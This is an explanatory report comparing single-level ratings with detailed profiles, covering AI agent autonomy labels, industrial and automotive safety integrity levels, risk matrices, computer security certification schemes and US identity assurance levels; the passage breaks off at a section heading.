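A model's capability and the autonomy people grant it are probably correlated. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people can also change how much autonomy they grant while the model stays the same.

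Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million actions by its customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A scale based on autonomy alone would rank the computer checks well above moving the chemicals, even though the checks were rated less risky. The ratings are rough, partly because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

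### The demand for one label

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that organisations need a common vocabulary for agents' autonomy so that controls can increase with autonomy, as they do for cars and drones. But the requirements for drones also depend on where they fly, which partly undermines the case for a single scale. A drone flying itself over a city faces different rules from one that a person controls over farmland.

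A stronger argument is that ordinary users won't read a long profile. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it might go. A label such as "asks before it buys anything" would help them more than either four ratings or "level 3".

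Company reviewers need something simple too, since they include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels per scale partly for this reason. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) developed eight dimensions of agency, checked them against 43 systems, then showed how to reduce them to a few broad types for particular purposes.

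*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a compromise that combines a single autonomy level with a detailed "operating envelope". An organisation would write an envelope for each use of an agent, listing what the agent may do and when it must refer a decision to someone else. The level would summarise how independently the agent may act, but the envelope would set the actual permissions. A manager could use the level to compare projects, while an engineer would configure the agent from the envelope. Cuneo and colleagues have so far illustrated the method only with a fictional bank, and they say it still needs testing.

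Regulators could also cause harm by building one form of supervision into a label. Anthropic argues against requiring human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its data show that people who stop approving each action may still be supervising.

For now, regulators would struggle to fill in a detailed profile for most agents on the market. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and they found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. A profile would at least show regulators where information is missing, which a single level would not.

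## Safety integrity levels for machines and cars

ExxonMobil's reviewers considered how much harm an agent's failure could do before deciding what to let it do. Engineers who build industrial machinery ask a similar question about the parts that prevent accidents and record the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL). The general standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and computer-based safety systems and defines four SILs.

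### One level for one safety function

A safety function is a single protective task, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to each function, so one machine can have several. On the Copenhagen metro, for example, train speed control is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The safety integrity level (SIL) sets how reliably a safety function must work. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) gives two sets of limits, one for functions that have to act at most once a year and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

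| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are roughly equivalent for a function that has to act once a year. A year has about 10,000 hours, so if the function fails 1 in every 10,000 times it has to act, it fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour.

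Suppose the pressure in a tank would get dangerously high once every ten years, and the operator will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If a second tank would reach that pressure only once in 200 years, its valve may fail once in every 25 times, which is SIL 1. Both tanks end up equally safe. The SIL measures how much risk the safety function has to remove, not how dangerous the plant is with or without it.

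### Worn parts and design errors

Hardware fails partly at random, as parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate the rate of these failures from the history of similar parts. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers can't use the failure history of parts to estimate errors of this kind.

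Testing can't practically show that software meets the failure rates required at the higher levels. To show with 95% confidence that software has fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would have to run it for about 300 million hours (roughly 34,000 years) without a dangerous failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 itself notes this difficulty.

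The standard therefore uses the same number in two ways. The SIL sets a failure rate that the hardware must meet, as shown by calculation, and determines how rigorously developers must work on the software. For software, SIL 1 requires sound ordinary practice, including documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment. Each higher SIL adds more demanding methods.

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the idea of safety integrity to guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The regulator introduced it as an alternative to probabilities, because it thought that nobody could treat design errors probabilistically. But IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to safety integrity levels. Bishop sees "no technical basis" for linking the recommended software methods to those rates.

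Bishop supports this with data from a real SIL 1 project of 200,000 lines of code. If a program contains N faults when a test of T hours begins, and the developers fix each fault as it appears, the failure rate after the test is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Bishop estimated that the program contained one or two dangerous faults at release for operational testing, and he used the final testing period of 1,060 hours as T. With two faults, the maximum rate is 2/(2.718 × 1,060), or one dangerous failure every 1,440 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system still met its actual safety needs because protections outside the software limited the harm, and it later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

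The same methods would probably have been good enough for a program of 10,000 lines, since a shorter program contains fewer faults. The methods' SIL 1 label was therefore too high for the longer program but about right for the shorter one.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added a separate scale, from SC 1 to SC 4, for protection against design errors, which it calls systematic capability (IEC, 2010). The first edition also distinguished this property but did not give it a scale. Designers check the systematic capability, the rate of random failures and the amount of redundancy in the hardware, and the lowest of the three results limits the SIL they can claim for the function. A controller with SIL 3 hardware and SC 2 software therefore supports SIL 2. Taking the lowest rating is reasonable because design errors and random failures can each disable the function, and the separate ratings show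 designers what to improve. But SC ratings for new software depend mostly on how people developed it, so Bishop's objection still applies.

### Three ratings behind a car's level

Carmakers use a version of the SIL called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. It comes from the standard ISO 26262, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the hazard analysis used to assign it. In this analysis, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three dimensions.

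| Rating | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | Not used | Over 10% of driving time | Not used |

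A table in ISO 26262, reproduced in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), gives the level for each of the 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of ratings. The standard contains no instruction to add the ratings, but the levels in the table correspond exactly to their sums.

| Sum | ASIL | Combinations (severity, exposure, controllability) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | (3,4,3) |
| 9 | C | (2,4,3), (3,3,3), (3,4,2) |
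| 8 | B | (1,4,3), (2,3,3), (2,4,2), (3,2,3), (3,3,2), (3,4,1) |
| 7 | A | (1,3,3), (1,4,2), (2,2,3), (2,3,2), (2,4,1), (3,1,3), (3,2,2), (3,3,1) |
| 6 or less | None | The other 18 |

Adding the exposure and controllability ratings amounts to multiplying probabilities, because each step represents roughly a factor of ten. Each step in exposure, at least from 2 to 4, makes the situation about ten times as common, and each step in controllability makes a driver about ten times as likely to fail. Adding severity is harder to justify, because it requires a value judgement that the step from severe to fatal injuries is equal to a tenfold change in probability.

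Three very different hazards can all be level B, as these invented examples show:

- (3,4,1): on the motorway, cruise control slowly speeds the car up. A crash could kill, and motorway driving is common, but almost any driver would brake in time.
- (1,4,3): in slow city traffic, the car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it. This causes only minor injuries, but the driver can't prevent it.
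- (3,2,3): stability control fails on an icy bend. The driver can't recover and may die, but few people spend much time on icy bends.

If the carmaker removes the driver, nobody can brake when the cruise control speeds up. Controllability goes from 1 to 3, which raises the sum from 8 to 10 and the level from B to D. The other two hazards stay at B, because drivers couldn't control them anyway. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* predicts that increasing automation will push some systems to higher ASILs for this reason. An engineer who had recorded only the level B could not tell which systems would move up.

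### Two Bs in place of a D

A level D requirement can be very expensive to meet, or impossible for a complex component. ISO 26262 therefore allows decomposition, in which designers split a requirement between two redundant elements that could each satisfy it alone. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits: D into C and A or into B and B, C into B and A, and B into A and A. The elements must be sufficiently independent of each other.

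If A to D stand for 1 to 4, the numbers always add up (3 + 1 = 4, 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 1 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2), which looks like arithmetic on ordinal labels.

The addition would be valid if each level meant a tenfold lower chance of failure. Suppose a level B element fails 1 time in 100 and a level D element 1 time in 10,000. Two independent B elements both fail 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 of the time, the same as one D element. But if a tenth of each element's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 930, and the pair is about as good as one level C element. Two copies of the same program are worse still, because they contain the same mistakes.

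ISO 26262 doesn't assume these probabilities. Its target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at both C and B, so the levels are not evenly spaced. Decomposition leaves these targets unchanged and relaxes only the rigour of development. Nobody has shown that each level of rigour makes design errors ten times less harmful, so the permitted splits are conventions, even though they look like sums.

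Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, two independent SC 2 elements can count as SC 3, one level higher, whereas two Bs in the car standard count as a D, two levels higher. While the first edition of IEC 61508 was in force, Redmill had heard someone say that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", although that edition contained no such rule. He traced the confusion to a British defence standard that did allow combinations, under strict conditions.

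Engineers write B(D) for a level B element that came from splitting a level D requirement between two elements. The D in brackets indicates that the work of integrating the two elements must still meet level D. A supplier who shortened the label to "B" would lose that information.

### A matrix that ranks backwards

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that combines categories for frequency and severity into a level such as low, medium or high. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that these matrices can be worse than useless when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe.

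*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which a hazard's frequency and severity always add up to the same number. Suppose that number is 0.75, both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk matrix rates the hazard medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. The actual risk is frequency times severity.

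| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Level in the matrix | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The hazard rated low is more than twice as risky as the others. Low hazards are also riskier than medium ones for any other numbers that add up to 0.75. A hazard rated low has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk is at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to pick the riskier of a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time.

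Cox also set out three conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every hazard in the top category must be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one, a gradual increase in both frequency and severity must not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top, and equal risks should get the same rating as far as a grid allows. Only one three-by-three matrix satisfies these conditions. Its left column and bottom row are low, its top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium.

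Even this matrix ranks some hazards incorrectly. If the categories are equally wide, a hazard with severity 1 and frequency 0.33 is rated low, although its risk is 0.33. A hazard with 0.34 for both is rated medium, although its risk is only about 0.12. No choice of levels can prevent such errors, because lines of equal risk are curved and the edges of the cells are straight.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix for this problem on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), so the conditions for failure were present. The matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones, but the risks it rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections. They conclude that a matrix should "inform, but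 not drive" decisions.

The result may be better partly because they used categories that grew tenfold at each step. On such scales, lines of equal risk are straight diagonals, and levels can follow them, as ASILs do. If every step on all three ASIL dimensions covered a tenfold range, a level A hazard could still be up to 100 times as risky as a level B one, but it could not be riskier than a level D one. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox himself accepted that matrices can be "very useful" when probability and severity rise together.

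### Rigour and evidence

Defenders of SILs and ASILs can reply that a level only has to set how carefully people work. For example, ISO 26262 highly recommends that level C software keep working in a reduced form after an error. At level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. A team that needs to know why a hazard is level D can look in the hazard analysis, which still contains all three ratings. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) would add to that record the test evidence behind each controllability rating, so that a reviewer could trace it.

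This defence works well for the engineers on a project, but less well for a customer who sees only the label on a product. Redmill objects to phrases like "a SIL 3 pump", because a pump's safety depends on what people use it for. A SIL is also based on how often a system fails, so it leaves out properties that may matter more, such as how fast the system recovers. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a brief loss of power and took about an hour to restart.

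Redmill considers SILs convenient but not essential, and doesn't want to abolish them. Anyone who derives a SIL properly has already done a thorough safety analysis, and could choose the development methods directly from that analysis. This is true for experts, but without SILs a supplier with a hundred customers would have to negotiate methods with each of them.

McDermid, a computer scientist, asks a more basic question that a complete hazard record does not answer, which is whether there is evidence that risk varies with the level. He would prefer evidence about the finished software to rules about how to develop it. In earlier work with Peter Lindsay, which Redmill cites, he complained that standards gave little guidance on judging whether a system had reached its level. As a measurable substitute, Bishop suggests a limit on the number of dangerous faults left in the software.

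More rigorous work very likely reduces mistakes, but Bishop's project suggests that the failure rates attached to the levels are unreliable for software. A SIL is therefore good evidence of what the developers did but much weaker evidence of how often their program will fail.

### AI in safety functions

A model trained on examples fits this system badly, because developers don't write its behaviour down in a specification that others can check. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what railway SILs require, and that railways therefore don't currently use AI in functions these levels cover.

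Accuracy and SILs use different units, but 99% accuracy is still far from the failure rates that SILs require. A model that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them are wrong. To stay below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, fewer than 1 in 3.6 trillion decisions can lead to such a failure. Most wrong decisions are harmless or soon corrected, but designers would need very strong evidence of that.

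ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reports that established safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it. It classifies each use of AI on two dimensions: how far existing standards can apply to the technology, and how much the AI can affect the system's safety. It describes the relative risk of each combination but doesn't propose a new SIL for AI. It also warns that a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, so an old assessment may no longer apply.

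One solution is to let AI run the machine and have conventional software keep it within safe limits. The conventional software can then meet the whole SIL or ASIL requirement, so the AI doesn't need a level of its own. This works for a machine that can stop safely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 mostly assumes a faulty function can be switched off, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep driving safely even after a fault.

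Another standard for cars, ISO 21448, deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. It has no ASILs. Instead, carmakers set acceptable limits for the remaining risk and collect evidence that they have met them, which is closer to what McDermid wanted.

Standards bodies are now turning the 2024 guidance into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as covering all types of AI technology. Part 1 will contain requirements. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

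Engineers may also use AI to assign the levels. *SAFARI* (2026) tested 18 configurations of language models on rating severity, exposure and controllability, then derived the ASIL from those ratings using ISO 26262's fixed table. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives each level equal weight, while a few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171. Because the table is fixed, the errors must have come from the models' three ratings.

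## Security ratings for computer systems, from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function that engineers have already chosen, such as closing a valve. Someone buying a secure computer also needs to know which protective functions it has. Security ratings have to cover at least two things, the functions, such as passwords or encryption, and assurance, which is the evidence that they work. Governments first combined these into one rating and later separated them, but many buyers kept looking at a single number.

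### One class for functions and evidence

The US government published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983, which people called the Orange Book after its cover. The revised edition from the Department of Defense (1985) sorts computer systems into seven classes and emphasizes keeping data secret. Class D is for systems that evaluators found unfit for any higher class. The table shows the main additions at each of the other six.

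| Class | Functions added | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Logins, and permissions on files | Tests for obvious ways round the protections |
| C2 | A log of each person's actions | A search for obvious flaws in the protection of that log |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users can't override | Expert analysis of the design and code |
| B2 | The same rules for everything in the system | A formal model of the rules |
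| B3 | Alerts about suspicious activity, and safe recovery after a failure | A protective core simple enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | None | Mathematical verification of the design |

Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. Up to B3, a manufacturer had to add both functions and evidence to move up a class.

The secrecy labels required from B1 upwards don't form a single order. Each document has a secrecy level and a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. Users may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its level and includes all its categories. Someone with top-secret clearance but no nuclear category can't read a secret nuclear document, and someone with secret nuclear clearance can't read anything top secret, so neither clearance ranks above the other. The Orange Book thus described people and documents with profiles but ranked computers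 in a single order.

The Department of Defense thought it "highly desirable" to have few classes. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gives several reasons for combining functions and evidence in each class. Evaluators work faster if they see many systems aimed at the same class, and manufacturers can spread their costs over more customers. The classes also guide buyers who don't know which functions belong together, and who might otherwise buy a system with sophisticated access controls but no log of who used them.

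However, the scheme gave no credit for anything its designers hadn't anticipated. Banks, for example, often care more about integrity (preventing improper changes to data) than about secrecy. In 1987, Clark and Wilson described a security model for such businesses, in which staff can change accounts only through approved programs. The National Research Council warned that a computer designed for this model might not qualify for an Orange Book class. Even if it did, its integrity functions would earn no extra credit. LOCK, a government-funded project, aimed to exceed A1 in both functions and assurance, but the Orange Book had no higher class.

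The classes also adapted slowly to new technology. In 1991, none of the rated computers had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. Buyers asked for "B1" networks of machines from many manufacturers, even though the classes described single products.

### Separate ratings in Europe

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated the two dimensions in *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991). The sponsor of an evaluation, often the manufacturer, states which functions the product has, either by writing its own list or by choosing a ready-made class. Five classes, F-C1 to F-B3, match the functions of the Orange Book, and others cover needs such as integrity (F-IN) and availability (F-AV). Evaluators then rate their confidence that the functions work correctly, from E0 (inadequate) to E6. They also rate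 the product's resistance to direct attack as basic, medium or high.

The five Orange Book function classes and six passing levels of confidence make 30 possible pairs, but the Orange Book named only six of them. C1 corresponds to F-C1 with E1, C2 to F-C2 with E2, and so on up to B3, which corresponds to F-B3 with E5. A1 corresponds to F-B3 with E6. In the United States, a product with the functions of C2 and much stronger evidence than C2 required would still have been rated C2.

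Not every pair makes sense. ITSEC points out that weak evidence would normally be inappropriate for functions that protect military secrets. Each evaluation gives all its functions the same level of confidence, so a sponsor that wants stronger evidence for the most important ones may need several evaluations of the same product. The National Research Council mostly welcomed the separation, but worried that the number of combinations would cause confusion and that manufacturers would economise on assurance.

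*Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* records a 1993 announcement by two US agencies that they would work with Canada and the Europeans on shared criteria. The result, the Common Criteria, became an international standard. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against which threats. It can base the target on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Evaluators traditionally gave the product an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7.

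An EAL combines minimum grades for several kinds of evidence, including how much of the product the tests cover, how hard evaluators look for vulnerabilities and how well the manufacturer keeps track of versions. So although the Common Criteria separated functions from assurance, it still summed up assurance in one level.

### A one-way device in all three schemes

A data diode lets data flow in only one direction, for example into a secret network but never out of it. The Australian company Tenix made one as part of its Interactive Link product line.

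Under the Orange Book, even class C1 requires a system to make users log in and to let them control access to files. A simple diode has no user accounts or files, so on a literal reading it would be in class D with the systems that failed. Evaluators had some freedom to interpret the requirements for unusual systems. A 1987 supplement also rated some features of network components separately, though often only as "none" or "present".

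ITSEC suited the diode much better, because Tenix could specify one-way flow as the function and have evaluators rate the evidence for it. Government Technology reports that Interactive Link was among the first security products to reach E6, the highest level. The Common Criteria also let the company specify the function separately. The *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* covers an evaluation completed in 2005. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did part of the work, which the validator judged equivalent to EAL7.

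Such high ratings are possible partly because a diode is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. The ratings don't cover functions the diode lacks, such as checking passwords or stopping an employee from walking out with a document. Yet Fox-IT, which sells a diode rated EAL7+, advertises it as "the highest-certified IT security product in the world". The evidence for Fox-IT's diode may well be stronger than the evidence for an operating system at EAL4, but the diode can't replace the operating system.

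### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had been certified at EAL4. It promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only casual or accidental attempts to break security. According to its own text, the profile isn't meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers.

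In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Shapiro translated this into advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone not completely trustworthy. He argued that an EAL without its profile "tells you absolutely nothing useful". A program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 but be useless to someone who needs a black screen. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile used for Windows was the most complete then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems did no better against it.

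He also criticized the level itself, comparing EAL4 to an audit that checks whether the paperwork is there but not whether the numbers are right. The comparison goes too far, because evaluators at EAL4 had to examine part of the source code and test the product. His criticism of the profile is stronger, because better evidence at EAL5 or EAL6 would only have made buyers more confident that Windows met requirements designed for a mild threat.

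One objection was that the profile itself describes the risk as "moderate". In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) blamed such wording on "grade inflation". He thought the people behind the Common Criteria exaggerated what the levels achieved because they feared assurance would look impossibly difficult. Another participant pointed out that businesses considered EAL4 good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that they did, but thought they were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

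Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstated what an EAL meant, and that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as expected. This supports part of Shapiro's case. Without a common profile, buyers had to compare long security targets written by different manufacturers, so they were tempted to compare EALs instead.

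Manufacturers encouraged the habit. The scheme produced both a level and a profile, but the title of Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* gives only the level. The plus sign means that the evaluation included something beyond the EAL4 requirements, but doesn't specify what. The problem of reporting only part of a result recurs with severity scores for software vulnerabilities.

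### Product types in place of levels

The US scheme eventually retired EALs. Patel (2026), who has evaluated products at an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* that every product of a given type must now meet the same protection profile exactly. Under the older method, the manufacturer wrote the test plan and evaluators checked its coverage against the manufacturer's description of the product, so two firewalls at EAL4 could have passed quite different tests. Profiles now prescribe the tests step by step, which makes products of the same type much easier to compare.

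However, nobody can earn a higher rating for deeper evidence, so the US scheme again cannot reward a project like LOCK. Evaluators under US profiles usually search public sources for known vulnerabilities and test the product against an attacker of only "basic" ability. Patel observes that products submitted for certification tend to attract much more capable attackers.

Detailed profiles also work only when their authors can list what a product should do. If a manufacturer claims twelve encryption options, an evaluator can test each one and may find that only nine work. Like SILs, profiles are poorly suited to machine-learning components, and Patel thinks it is still unclear what a profile should require of one.

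International recognition also shifted towards common profiles and away from high EALs. More than thirty countries accept one another's certificates under an agreement that they revised in 2014. The earlier version covered certificates up to EAL4. Under the revised one, countries have to recognise assurance above EAL2 only if the product meets a profile developed jointly by several countries, and then only up to EAL4. A data diode evaluated at EAL7 without such a profile would be recognised abroad only up to EAL2, unless another agreement applied.

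### Europe's two levels

The EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme for the Common Criteria, came into use in February 2025. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how thoroughly evaluators looked for exploitable weaknesses, which the Common Criteria grade from 1 to 5 under the name AVA_VAN. According to the regulation published by EUR-Lex (2025), an AVA_VAN level shows how much evaluation went into determining a product's resistance to attack.

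| EUCC level | AVA_VAN grade | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 or 2 | Basic |
| High | 3 | Somewhat better than basic |
| High | 4 | Moderate |
| High | 5 | Highly capable |

This is more useful than the EAL to a buyer who mainly wants to know what sort of attacker a product can withstand. But "high" covers a wide range, from products tested against attackers slightly better than basic to those tested against experts with plenty of time and equipment. The rating also applies only to the functions in the security target, so a diode and an operating system could both be "high" while protecting against different things.

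Buyers can recover some of the detail from the certificates. QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* explains that these always state the AVA_VAN grade and may still show an EAL. Some European rules use both. The text reproduced by Lexaris calls for an EAL4 evaluation and vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN 5 for the hardware that protects cryptographic keys in digital identity wallets. This requires a much more determined search for weaknesses than EAL4 alone, but not the formal design work of the highest EALs.

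### Whether better ratings meant better security

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which collected 5,356 current and archived certificates and used software to match the products to a public vulnerability database. It found at least one vulnerability for 362 products. In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89% of the software's matches were correct, though it probably missed other matches.

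They then measured rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and depend only on the order of the levels. If higher levels went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, the correlation would be negative.

| Rating | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |

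Products with higher EALs had about as many known vulnerabilities as others, but theirs were somewhat less severe on average. The result for AVA_VAN gives only weak support to Europe's choice, since the result for version control was just as strong. These figures don't establish that stricter evaluation caused the difference, because simple products can reach high levels more easily and may have milder flaws anyway. Janovsky and colleagues had to leave smartcards out of this analysis because the smartcard industry reports few of its vulnerabilities to the public database.

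Some failures occurred at high levels. Chips certified as resistant to highly capable attackers had a flaw, ROCA, that let attackers work out secret keys. Patel recounts a cruder case, in which someone defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in it and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

There seems to be no direct evidence that separating functions from assurance made products more secure. A good test would compare similar products under the Orange Book and ITSEC, or follow one type of product through the change from EALs to exact profiles. No study appears to have tested whether buyers who saw separate ratings made better purchases. Patel would like certificates to include more detail, but wonders whether buyers would read it.

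### Cost and delay

Manufacturers have complained about slow evaluations since the Orange Book. The National Research Council found in 1991 that slow checks of finished products delayed their release. The Council recommended that independent experts review a product's design early and then judge the finished version by its record in use. This would have brought products to market sooner, but the first customers would have had less assurance.

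Evaluation remained slow and expensive under the Common Criteria. Janovsky and colleagues say it takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Shapiro thought Microsoft had spent millions on documentation for Windows 2000. Separate ratings probably add to the work, because evaluators may face a new combination of functions each time. Standard profiles reduce the work, since a manufacturer can read the tests and run them before paying a laboratory.

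Delay can also make a certified product less secure. A certificate covers one version in one configuration, so an operator who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version, while one who waits keeps running software with a known flaw. Manufacturers can get approval for small changes without a full new evaluation, but Janovsky and colleagues found one product whose manufacturer used this process to fix three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the EUCC's rules on maintaining certificates after such changes, less than a year after the scheme came into use.

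## Identity assurance levels split into three

A government website often has to establish that the person opening an account is who they claim to be, and that the person logging in later is the one who opened it. For more than a decade, US agencies used a single level to express their confidence in both, much as the Orange Book had combined functions with assurance.

### Four levels for two questions

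In December 2003, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assign one of four assurance levels to every online service that had to authenticate its users. *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (M-04-04; Bolten, 2003) defined assurance as both confidence in the identity check a person went through to get a credential, such as a password, and confidence that the person using the credential is the one who received it. NIST, the US standards institute, supplied the technical requirements.

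| Level | Identity check | Login | Example in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A password is enough | Customising a page on the Department of Education's website |
| 2 | Basic | A password is enough | Changing an address with Social Security |
| 3 | Stricter | Two factors, such as a password and a code from a device | Sending confidential patent documents |
| 4 | In person | Two factors, including a hardware device | Consulting criminal records |

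Agencies rated the harm an error could cause in six categories, including financial loss, release of sensitive information and personal safety. They then chose the lowest level that covered every category, so the worst harm determined the level. If a misused login could lead to serious injury, the service needed Level 4 even if the other harms were minimal. The weakest step in the credential process limited the credential's overall assurance. Bolten warned that this step could compromise the others, and wanted all the steps to be equally strong.

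This works for a tax office, which gains little from a strong login if anyone can open an account in someone else's name. It works less well when only one of the two risks changes. In Bolten's examples, an employee who handles sensitive client data needs Level 2 on the agency's premises, but an investigator who opens such data on a laptop in people's homes needs Level 4. The laptop makes it easier for a thief to get into her account but gives the agency no new reason to doubt who she is. Level 4 still called for a stricter identity check.

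### A health service that doesn't need names

Suppose an agency runs a health tracker in which people record their symptoms. It doesn't need their real names, but it must keep others from reading their records. If releasing the records would do moderate harm, the 2003 table assigned the tracker to Level 3, which provided the two-factor login but also required an identity check. Level 1 required no identity check but accepted a password alone. Level 2 was the worst choice, since it required the check and still accepted a password alone.

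If the agency added a second factor to a Level 1 service, the service would stay at Level 1, and other organisations could not tell from the level that its login was strong. *Vectors of Trust* (Richer and Johansson, 2018) describes the same problem for a whistle-blower, whose anonymous account gets a low level however strong its credential is.

Bolten had partly anticipated this. He listed cases where anonymity might be desirable, such as when an agency only needs to know that a user is the person who originally supplied some information. But he thought anonymous credentials generally suited only Levels 1 and 2. The conflict worsened in 2014, when an executive order required agencies to use multiple authentication factors wherever they gave citizens online access to personal data.

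### Separate levels from 2017

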